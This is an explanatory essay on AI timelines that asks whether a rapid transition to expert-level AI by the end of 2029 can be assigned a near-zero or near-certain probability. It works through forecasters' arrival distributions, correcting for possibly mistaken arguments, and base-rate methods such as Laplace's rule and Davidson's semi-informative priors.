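# AI timelines under deep uncertainty: can a rapid transition in the next few years be ruled out?

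## What would it mean to rule out a rapid transition soon?

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, though definitions vary. Some forecasters instead estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Published estimates range from the next year or two to the next century, and as of early December 2026 forecasters have no agreed method for choosing among them.

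A rapid transition is a shift, within months or a few years, from AI that assists experts to AI that outperforms them at nearly all cognitive work. Some people believe this cannot happen in the three years to the end of 2029, while others believe it is bound to. Both are strong claims, because they put the probability close to zero or close to one.

### Date, speed and diffusion

Discussions of AI timelines often conflate three questions: when a milestone arrives, how fast the change is once it begins, and how long the effects take to spread through the economy. The second is called takeoff speed. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after that.

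In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra separates the date of AGI from the speed of the change that follows. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year afterwards. People who agree on 2028 as the date for AGI could give very different answers. On the fast view, AI that automates AI research improves its successors so quickly that vastly superhuman systems exist within months, and technologies that would have taken humans centuries follow in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop of AI improving AI starts only once machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making the hardware, but the world still becomes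 unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science would go modestly faster than before or merely keep up a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

Forecasters measure takeoff speed in several ways. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. AI "could readily" automate a task if there are capable systems and enough copies of them, even if no firm has put them to work. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives a definition from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that uses economic output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Output that doubles in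 four years grows by about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff can involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI to diffuse slowly, with transformative economic and social effects taking decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines this view. They could be right even if AI outperformed experts at nearly all cognitive work in 2028, provided hospitals, courts and factories then took until 2050 to reorganise around it. Capability and diffusion are not fully independent, since the effects of systems as powerful as those on Cotra's fast view would presumably not depend on ordinary adoption. But slow diffusion alone is no reason to rule out a rapid transition in what AI can do.

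A rapid transition soon is therefore a joint claim about date and speed:

P(soon and rapid) = P(soon) × P(rapid, given soon)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will automate all coding at the leading AI company by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that AI that outperforms experts generally will follow in under a year. The chance of both is 20%, but only if the 50% is the chance of a fast transition *given* the early date, which may differ from the chance of a fast transition in general. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by a forecasting group, 17% of all runs had a self-improvement loop at least as strong as the central assumption of the group's previous, more aggressive model. Among runs in which superhuman coding AI arrived in 2027, the share was 35%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, was not sure the link is real, because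 if that AI arrived late, vast amounts of computing power would already have accumulated, which might make the takeoff very fast.

How much the second factor lowers the probability depends on which milestone is being forecast. If the forecast is for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrival by the end of 2029 would already mean getting there from the systems of late 2026 in about three years, so the second factor should lower the probability only a little further. If the forecast is for some weaker "AGI", most of the question about speed is still open.

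### Milestones with blurred edges

AGI has no sharp definition, but the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that forecasts of it still have value, contrary to some commentators who consider them worthless for that reason. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, which hikers are right to plan for from the valley even though they can't tell exactly when they enter it and may disagree about it. On this view, the vagueness matters little when AGI is far off but a good deal when it is close. If reasonable people could disagree by three years about when AGI had arrived, the difference between a forecast of 2030 and one of 2060 would still be meaningful, but the difference between 2027 and 2029 might not be.

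People already disagree about whether AI has reached human-level intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* in February 2026, calls the evidence clear in its subtitle. Cotra had rejected a similar claim the month before in Planned Obsolescence, where she compared two current definitions of AGI. OpenAI's definition requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Wikipedia's requires AI that matches or surpasses humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first and fail the second, since "most" is a lower bar than "virtually all".

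Two people's dates are hard to compare because they may refer to different milestones. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which AI Futures Project cites, produced a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Most readers would expect these milestones to arrive close together, but the medians are 69 years apart. Cotra adds that people with the very shortest timelines, of a year or two, disproportionately have a milder version of AGI in mind. So a forecaster who says 2028 and another who says 2035 may disagree about what will happen, about what "AGI" means, or somewhat about both. Stating the milestone with every date would remove this ambiguity.

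### Reading a forecast of a date

A full forecast is an arrival distribution, a probability distribution over the date when a milestone is reached. Ord writes most about the forecast by Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AI to advance quickly. His milestone is AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

The mode of Kokotajlo's forecast, the single most likely date, was in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His median, the date with even chances on either side, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027, with a 10% chance of earlier arrival, to some time after 2050, with a 90% chance. The distribution is skewed right because the milestone can't arrive before the present but could arrive decades from now. The mode of such a distribution comes well before the median, so 2028 can be the most likely year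 even though the milestone will probably not have arrived by then.

People confuse the mode with the median. Kokotajlo and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It kept 2027 as its year because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, although his median had already moved to 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians, a mistake that AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tried to correct.

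Ord also divided the distribution by US presidential terms. The first column of figures below is his, and the other two are calculated from it. The last column gives each term's average hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in the next year if it has not happened yet.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance if it has not arrived earlier | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
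| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | about 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | – | – |

The average hazard rate is higher in the second period than in the first, even though the distribution peaks in the first. Someone who held this distribution and reached January 2029 without the milestone should still put the chance of it arriving in the next four years at almost one in two. The rate declines only after that, as evidence builds up that something is harder than it looked. For the three years to the end of 2029, the figures imply a probability between 37% and 50%. The lower bound adds a quarter of the second period's 35% to the first period's 28%, and the true share for 2029 should be larger than a quarter because the curve slopes down from its peak. The upper bound comes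 from the median, which lies in 2030.

The far tail of the distribution is less reliable. In December 2025 Kokotajlo put the chance of no AGI by 2050 at about 6%, according to AI Futures Project, while Ord's reading of the distribution leaves at least 10% beyond that year. The difference hardly affects the estimates for the years before 2030, but it is a reminder that these figures are judgements rather than measurements.

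Such judgements are good if they are well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. One outcome is a weak test of calibration. An arrival in 2027 would not vindicate Kokotajlo, nor would one in 2045 refute him, because he left 24% for dates after January 2037. Overconfidence is one form of bad calibration, in which the forecaster states probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or intervals too narrow, for the evidence.

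Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone has since moved earlier, by about a year and a half in April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's timelines shortened slightly again in August. A larger change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave a 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028, compared with less than 27% in the March distribution.

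The November figure is a conditional forecast that assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. Converting it to an unconditional forecast requires the probability of a slowdown. If the conditional probability is 50%, the chance of a slowdown is 30%, and a slowdown would push the milestone past 2027, then the unconditional probability is 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. A conditional forecast also doesn't establish what a slowdown would cause, a weakness of the method that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes. Perhaps governments and companies will hold back only if AI is advancing alarmingly fast. The futures without a slowdown would then include many in which progress was disappointing anyway.

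### The thesis and its mirror

Here, ruling out a rapid transition by the end of 2029 means giving it a probability near zero, say below 1%, so low that a government or a company could leave it out of its plans. Few people would defend the literal claim that it cannot happen, which implies a probability of zero. The thesis is that the evidence does not justify even the near-zero estimate.

To deny that the probability is below 1% is to say that it is 1% or more, and nothing further. Someone who puts it at 5% denies the claim and also expects, with 95% confidence, that the three years will pass without a rapid transition. It helps to keep three words apart:

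- *Possible* means only that nothing known excludes the event. Thirty heads in a row from a fair coin are possible, at odds of about one in a billion, and nobody plans for them.
- *Not negligible* means a probability of 1% or more. The exact line is a convention, and where the stakes are high enough even smaller chances may deserve attention.
- *Probable* means more likely than not, above 50%.

Ruling out a rapid transition is a stronger claim than calling it unlikely, and being unable to rule it out does not mean it is coming. Ord gives the example in Forethought of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. An eruption is unlikely, but the mayor would be negligent to act as if it had been ruled out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar position in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November 2026. He put the chance that AI able to fully automate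 AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also called it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in that year no meaningful chance, and advised against any plan that fails if these events come later.

The same standard applies to the opposite claim, that a rapid transition will certainly happen by the end of 2029. This claim puts the probability above 99%, and the evidence does not justify that either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, came close to making it in February 2025, when he wrote that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would exist "almost certainly no later than 2030". His deadline is a year later, and "almost certainly" could mean 99% or only 90%, which would make the stated chance of being wrong ten times higher.

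To put the probability of a rapid transition in the next few years below 1%, one has to rule out every way it could happen, including ways nobody has described yet. To put it above 99%, one has to rule out every source of delay, including a missing capability, a shortage of chips or money, a slow takeoff after an early start, and a decision by governments to stop. It is easy to overlook that governments might step in, because the most striking forecasts assume they won't.

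Forecasters can disagree widely about a rapid transition without any of them calling it impossible or certain, because any probability between 1% and 99% avoids both claims. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, eight years after Kokotajlo's for expert-level AI, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. He therefore gave about a 10% chance of arrival by early 2029, while Kokotajlo gave 28%. Part of this difference arose because they were forecasting different milestones.

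## What does a probability near zero require?

A median forecast of expert-level AI in the 2040s doesn't determine how likely it is to arrive in the next three years. Half of the probability falls before the median, and how much of that half falls in those three years depends on the shape of the distribution.

### The same chance every year

The simplest shape has a hazard rate that never changes. If the median is m years away, the chance that the milestone is still missing falls to a half after m years, a quarter after 2m years, and 2^(−t/m) after t years. The chance of arrival within t years is whatever remains:

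P(arrival within t years) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

If the median forecast is 12 years away, the chance of arrival within three years is 1 − 2^(−3/12), or about 16%. If the median is 24 years away, the chance is about 8%. Doubling the median roughly halves the short-run chance, so a forecaster needs a median of about 207 years to get down to 1%. That means even odds that the milestone will not have been reached by 2233.

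That is far later than the dates given by people known for long timelines. Ord's example in Forethought is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. At a constant hazard rate, a median 19 years away gives about a 10% chance within three years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 12 years away, and he gives it about a one in five chance of arriving in the first five years, compared with one in four at a constant hazard rate.

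By the same formula, a probability near one requires an equally extreme median. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate needs a median of about five months to be 99% sure of arrival within three years.

### How thin is the early tail?

A constant rate suits someone who has no idea whether the chance is rising or falling, and who sets the rate by, for example, how long researchers have tried without success. Many sceptics, however, think the chance is very low now and will rise once researchers have solved problems that still stand in the way. Their distribution can have the same median as a constant-rate one but much less probability in the first few years.

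The lognormal distribution is a common choice. It treats uncertainty about a waiting time as a matter of factors, so that a wait three times shorter than the median is as likely as one three times longer. Suppose the 80% interval runs from the median divided by r to the median multiplied by r. Then

P(arrival within 3 years) = Φ(1.28 × ln(3/m) / ln r)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its middle. With a median of 24 years and an 80% interval from 8 to 72 years, r is 3, and three years from now lies about 2.4 standard deviations below the middle. The chance of arrival by then is about 0.8%. If the interval instead runs from 4 to 144 years, r is 6, the distance shrinks to 1.5 standard deviations, and the chance is about 7%. The median hasn't moved, yet the short-run chance has grown ninefold.

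| Arrival distribution | Chance within 3 years, median 12 years | Chance within 3 years, median 24 years | Median that gives a 1% chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 16% | 8% | 207 years |
| Lognormal, r = 3 | 5% | 0.8% | 22 years |
| Lognormal, r = 4 | 10% | 3% | 37 years |
| Lognormal, r = 6 | 16% | 7% | 78 years |

So a forecaster can consistently hold a median of 24 years and a three-year chance below 1%. The low chance depends partly on the late median and partly on the narrow interval, particularly its early end. With a lognormal forecast and a median of 24 years, staying just under 1% requires a 10% point no earlier than about seven and a half years from now. Actual forecasters have tended to put their 10% point earlier relative to their median. Both Ord and Kokotajlo put it at about a quarter of the time to their median, which with a median of 24 years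 would give a three-year chance of about 3%.

Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen found a similar effect with a different curve, in a working paper introduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper*. They forecast when researchers will have a clear idea of how much progress AGI still needs, which should happen some time before AGI itself. They argued for the heavily skewed Pareto distribution and concluded that it calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median does.

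One reason for a thin early tail could be that several discoveries are still missing and have to come in order. If the median stays at 24 years and each discovery arrives at its own constant rate, the chance of completing them all within three years is the 8% above for one missing discovery, about 2% for two, and about 0.5% for three. A forecaster who knew that three discoveries were missing could therefore put the chance below 1%.

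But nobody has a reliable way to count them. Suppose the forecaster thinks three are missing, which implies a 0.5% chance, but gives some weight to the possibility that one would be enough, which implies 8%. To keep the overall chance below 1%, the forecaster has to give that possibility less than about 7% weight, and so be at least about 93% confident in the count of three.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

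The count of missing discoveries is only one thing that a forecaster could get wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treated the problem in general, with the fear that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth as their test case. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they pointed out, really gives the chance of a catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let E be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

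P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The last term contains the chance of the event if the argument is unsound, which can serve as a fallback probability. It need not be high, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The total risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* applies the same reasoning to an election model that gives the incumbent a 0.999999999 probability of winning. Someone relying only on the model should still be much less confident than that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that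 the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of an error in the physics is vastly greater than that.

For AI, suppose an argument gives a 0.1% chance of a rapid transition within three years. A forecaster trusts the argument at 90%, and would otherwise put the chance at 15%, roughly what a constant hazard rate gives for a median of 12 years. The total is

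0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 15% ≈ 1.6%

and the second term supplies almost all of it. To get below 1%, the forecaster has to trust the argument at about 94%. A more extreme argument hardly helps. Even one that would show the transition to be strictly impossible, if it were sound, needs trust of more than 93%.

A requirement of 94% may be hard to meet. Ord and colleagues collected examples of failure from fields with far better theories than AI forecasting has. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it. Kelvin's case is more worrying for anyone who wants to rule something out, because checking his work could not have revealed an effect that physicists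 had not yet discovered.

Experts have sometimes been wrong to call an event impossible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science and economics. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that the experts had given little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that experience and access to classified information made no difference, but style of thinking did. According to Cato Unbound, the less accurate experts tended to apply one analytical tool to many fields and were far more likely to use words such as "certain" and "impossible".

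Tetlock's 15% should not go straight into the formula as a probability for AI, because his experts mostly forecast politics and economics, and people who set forecasting questions tend to choose events whose outcome is uncertain. His results are better evidence about the formula's other input, how much to trust a confident expert's argument, and they suggest that 94% trust is hard to justify.

### A worked case for less than 1%

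Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reach a probability near zero and show every step in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They list ten conditions that must all be met by 2043, including the right algorithms, cheap enough computation, capable robots, a vast expansion of chip production, and the avoidance of wars and heavy regulation. They estimate the probability of each, given the ones before it, at between 16% and 95%, and the product is 0.4%. Their probability for the end of 2029 would presumably be even lower.

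They conceded that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". They checked for two errors, overlooking alternative routes and using probabilities that ignore the earlier steps, and believed they had avoided both. Even so, the result is sensitive to the ten estimates. Their geometric mean is about 58%, and if it were just over 63%, the product would pass 1%. Errors of that size could easily run in the same direction, because the same two people made all ten estimates with the same general outlook. Raising only the lowest estimate could also be enough. That estimate is 16%, for AI that can do a person's work for less than $25 an hour, and if that step were certain, the product would be 2.5%.

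This estimate must also allow for the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. If the chance would be 10% were the ten-step argument wrong, keeping the total below 1% requires about 94% confidence that the argument is sound. If it would be 45%, the required confidence is almost 99%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves agreed that it is prudent to avoid high confidence in any scenario about uninvented technology.

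Their milestone is also much harder to reach than a rapid transition. It includes robots and deployment at scale, and they explicitly set a higher bar than "expensive superhuman AGI". A reader could accept all ten of their estimates and still think it quite possible that AI that is expensive and has no robot bodies will outperform experts at nearly all cognitive work by the end of 2029.

### The same allowance for near-certainty

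Ord and colleagues noted that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one. If an argument gives a 99% chance of a rapid transition by the end of 2029, 90% trust in that argument and the same fallback of 15% give a total of about 91%. That is still a confident forecast, but the chance of no rapid transition by then has risen from 1% to about 9%, so a plan that fails in those cases looks much worse.

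Only complete trust in the argument would bring this total back to 99%, because any weight on the 15% fallback lowers it. An argument that gives 99.9% could bring the total to 99% with trust of about 99%. That is more than the 94% required on the sceptical side, because a fallback of 15% is much closer to zero than to one. For someone whose fallback was 85%, the sceptical side would require more trust than the other.

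### Would every strange event become likely?

Doubt about an argument can turn 0.1% into 1.6%, but it can't do the same for every event that we can't rule out with certainty. Nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, for example, and Ord and colleagues had to answer people who raised this case. A method that gave every bizarre event a chance above 1% would be useless. It would also break the rules of probability, because the chances of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than one.

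The formula multiplies the doubt by the fallback probability, so it doesn't have that effect. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket and, from a count of the tickets, puts its chance of winning at one in ten million. The count may be wrong, but that gives no reason to favour this ticket over the others. If the fallback probability is one in a million and the buyer has 90% trust in the count, the chance of winning is still only about one in five million. The pencil has no plausible way to end the world, so its fallback probability is negligible too.

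The philosopher David Thorstad (2025) pressed the objection harder in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He was discussing claims about the very long-term future, such as the claim that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall for good. He complained that defenders of such claims often answer criticism by assigning them a probability of 1% or so, without new evidence, and relying on the enormous stakes to make them matter anyway, which anyone can do. He imagined a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and said he would give it a probability below 10^−100. Most specific stories about the future must have tiny probabilities, so a probability that isn't tiny needs an argument.

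Thorstad is right about this, and it limits what the formula can do for AI timelines. We can't justify a fallback of 15% just because nobody has disproved a rapid transition. If there were no positive grounds to expect one, the fallback might be 0.01%, and a total below 1% would need no special defence. The formula can't supply those grounds. They have to come from the progress of AI systems, the efforts of companies such as OpenAI to build AGI, and informed forecasters who give early dates a substantial chance. A future of compulsory carols has no such support. It is also a single, very detailed story, whereas AI could come to outperform experts in many different ways.

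Thorstad's warning about claims with several parts also applies here, because the fallback has to cover the speed of the transition as well as its date. If some weaker form of AGI has a 15% chance of arriving within three years, and the change that follows is rapid in only half of those cases, the fallback drops to 7.5%. The trust needed to stay below 1% then falls from 94% to 88%.

Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the writers Thorstad had criticised, replied in a comment on a cross-posted copy of the essay that people can reasonably disagree about what is initially implausible, and that neither side's starting point is justified by default. A sceptic who starts below 1% has made no mathematical mistake, but should give reasons for that figure, just as someone who starts at 15% should.

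### Working with a guess

The 15% and the 90% are both guesses. Ord and colleagues thought few would dispute that we have very little idea of the chance of disaster if the collider's safety report is flawed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar complaint about AI risk by pointing out that the *Challenger* space shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to use rough numbers, even though any particular number may be wrong.

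One can calculate how high the fallback could be before the total reached 1%, without first estimating it. For an argument that gives 0.1%, the limits are as follows.

| Trust in the argument | Highest fallback that keeps the total below 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 2% |
| 80% | about 5% |
| 90% | about 9% |
| 95% | about 18% |
| 99% | about 90% |

Anyone who relies on such an argument to rule out a rapid transition has to defend both numbers in some row of this table, or at a point between two rows. At 90% trust, for example, the fallback must stay below 9%, which is about what a constant hazard rate gives for a median of 22 years. This requirement holds even if nobody knows the true fallback.

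Ord and colleagues also applied their reasoning to their own paper. They calculated that even with a 90% chance that their correction was misguided, the one-in-a-billion risk should still rise about a hundredfold. In the AI example, the corrected estimate of 1.6% is only slightly above 1%, and averaging it equally with the uncorrected 0.1% gives about 0.85%. A lower fallback probability or a better argument would also bring the estimate below 1%, so the example doesn't prove that every careful person must end up above it.

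A better case might combine several arguments that fail independently. Ord and colleagues praised a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. Its first argument was that any black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would still keep their electric charge, and they would have to lose it to pose a danger that black holes made by cosmic rays do not. If that was wrong as well, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars ruled out black holes that grow fast enough to threaten the Earth. With AI, two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to hold would both fail just 4% of the time. If the chance of a rapid transition is 15% when both fail and 0.1% when at least one holds, the total is about 0.7%.

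The hard part of justifying a probability near zero is finding arguments against a rapid transition that are independent of each other. For example, a discovery that let AI systems do the same work with far less computation would defeat both the argument that chips will run short and the argument that AI will stay too expensive to run.

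## What do seventy years without AGI say about the next three?

One argument against an early date is that seventy years of effort have not produced AGI, so three more probably won't either. Researchers have been trying to build it since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, usually considered the start of the field. People who think AI has already reached human-level intelligence will reject the premise that AGI has yet to be built. If the argument alone put the chance well below 1%, everyone else could rule out an early arrival without studying algorithms, chips or any AI system. It might also supply a less arbitrary fallback probability than 15%.

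### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and assumed that every value of this probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset. His rule of succession follows from these assumptions. After N trials without a success, the chance of success on the next one is

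1 / (N + 2)

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials, then taking the share of successes in the total, gives the same answer.

If each year since 1956 is a trial, N is 70 and the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. It falls slightly with each further failure, and the chance over three years is

1 − (71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74) = 3/74, or about 4%

The rule gives absurd answers for the early years of AI research. In 1956, with N at zero, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that in 2003 the rule would also have given the Gherkin, a newly finished London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. The rule ignores people's prior knowledge that new buildings rarely fall down and that ambitious research rarely succeeds at once.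 Some of the initial optimism remains in its later estimates. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that the rule starts by treating all probabilities of success as equally likely. This makes a probability between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed.

The rule's estimate also depends on the length of a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance that the next decade will have no earthquake either, while the other treats it as ten one-year trials and finds a 52% chance.

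Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to replace separate trials with continuous time. If an event has not happened in T years of observation, their formula gives the chance that it happens in the next t years as

1 − 1 / (1 + t/T)

With T at 70 and t at 3, the formula again gives AGI a chance of about 4%, because the length of a trial hardly matters after seventy failures. It removes the arbitrary choice of trial length, but it is still optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it gives poor guidance when there were good reasons to expect a long wait, unless the period of observation is long enough to outweigh those reasons.

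### Davidson's four inputs

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to add some of the missing knowledge. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on the resources going into AI research and the news that nobody has built AGI. This person knows how ambitious research usually goes but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

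His method needs four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first trial, judged before any failures. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%.
- The number of *virtual successes* determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. It works like the imaginary success in Laplace's rule, but need not equal one.
- The *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count. Failure before then says little about the chance afterwards.
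- The *trial definition* says what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a given increase in research.

Suppose there are v virtual successes and f virtual failures. The first-trial probability, ftp for short, is the share of successes among them, v/(v + f). Each real failure adds one to the total, so after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is v/(v + f + n). Dividing the top and bottom by v gives

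chance on the next trial = 1 / (1/ftp + n/v)

With a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success, the estimate follows Laplace's rule. If the first-trial probability is 1/300 instead, still with one virtual success, then after 70 years without AGI the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370. Over the next three years it is 3/372, or about 0.8%, which is about a fifth of the 4% that Laplace's rule gives.

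Seventy years without AGI have lowered that estimate by only about a fifth. In 1956, the same first-trial probability would have implied a 1.0% chance of AGI in the first three years. The drop is small because someone who always expected AGI to take centuries should not be much surprised that it didn't arrive in seven decades. A very low estimate from this method therefore comes mostly from a very low starting probability. Davidson concluded that the lack of success so far is not strong evidence that the probability is very low.

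The number of virtual successes matters more when the first-trial probability is high. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explanation of Davidson's method, gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 100 failed trials. With one virtual success the estimate halves to 1/200, but with ten it falls only to 1/110. Many virtual successes represent confidence about how hard the problem is, so failures change the estimate little. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1. After 70 failed years, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, choosing 0.5 instead of 1 reduces the three-year chance from 0.8% to 0.7%.

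Moving the start date also makes a modest difference. Computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable in about 2000, and counting failures only from then raises the three-year chance to 0.9%. One could instead argue that people have tried to automate their work since at least 5000 BC. Davidson weighted those early years by their economic growth, because little changed in most of them, and found that they add about 220 trials, which lowers the chance to about 0.5%.

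### How likely was success in the first year?

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. Davidson estimated it from reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble the attempt to build AGI.

He thought the most informative class was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, his conservative estimate was only a 25% chance of success within 100 years, or a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate was a 50% chance within 50 years, or 1/50. He thought a first-trial probability below 1/3000 was hard to justify, as even 1/3000 would mean only a 3% chance of success within a century of sustained work.

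The other classes mostly kept the estimate from getting too high. If scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and each had a first-trial probability well above 1/100, we would have to expect implausibly many to arrive every decade. Technologies that transform work and society are also rare. Davidson assumed there had been two in history, allowed for the faster progress of recent times, and got an upper limit of 1/130. Mathematicians have resolved about one in 170 notable open conjectures per year. This class had the best data, but he thought it was the least relevant, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

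From these arguments he chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He called the arguments fairly weak and thought one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. For the three years to the end of 2029, the range implies a chance between 0.3% and 1.7%. A 1% chance corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/230, well inside the range. So someone who counts calendar years and knows nothing else can reasonably put the chance above or below 1%.

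### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort because they give 1966 and 2026 the same weight, although far more people work on AI now, with far more computing power.

Davidson alternatively defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, measured in researcher-years. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires. A field that grows at a steady rate then has the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field has more. He took 4.3% a year, the average growth rate of American research between 1930 and 2014, as normal, and set the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at that rate would get the same forecast as before.

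The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year. At that rate, each year of AI research is worth about two and a half years in a normal field. The seventy past years become about 174 normal years and the next three become 7.4, so with a first-trial probability of 1/300 per normal year the chance is

7.4 / (300 + 174 + 7.4 − 1), or about 1.5%

The chance roughly doubles, rather than rising by the full factor of two and a half, because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed.

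Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To compare computation with research, he used a finding that better image recognition algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research had roughly doubled over the same period, so in his central case he treated one doubling of research as worth five doublings of computation. A tenfold increase in computation then counts as about eleven normal years.

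Davidson estimated that computation had grown by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, when OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3. To extend the count, this report assumes that the largest training run is now a thousand times the size of GPT-3's and will grow another tenfold or hundredfold by the end of 2029. The table compares the results, all with one virtual success and a start in 1956. The figures for the next three years are new calculations using his method.

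| First-trial probability, per normal year | Calendar years | Research effort | Computation, tenfold growth by 2029 | Computation, hundredfold growth by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 1/300 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
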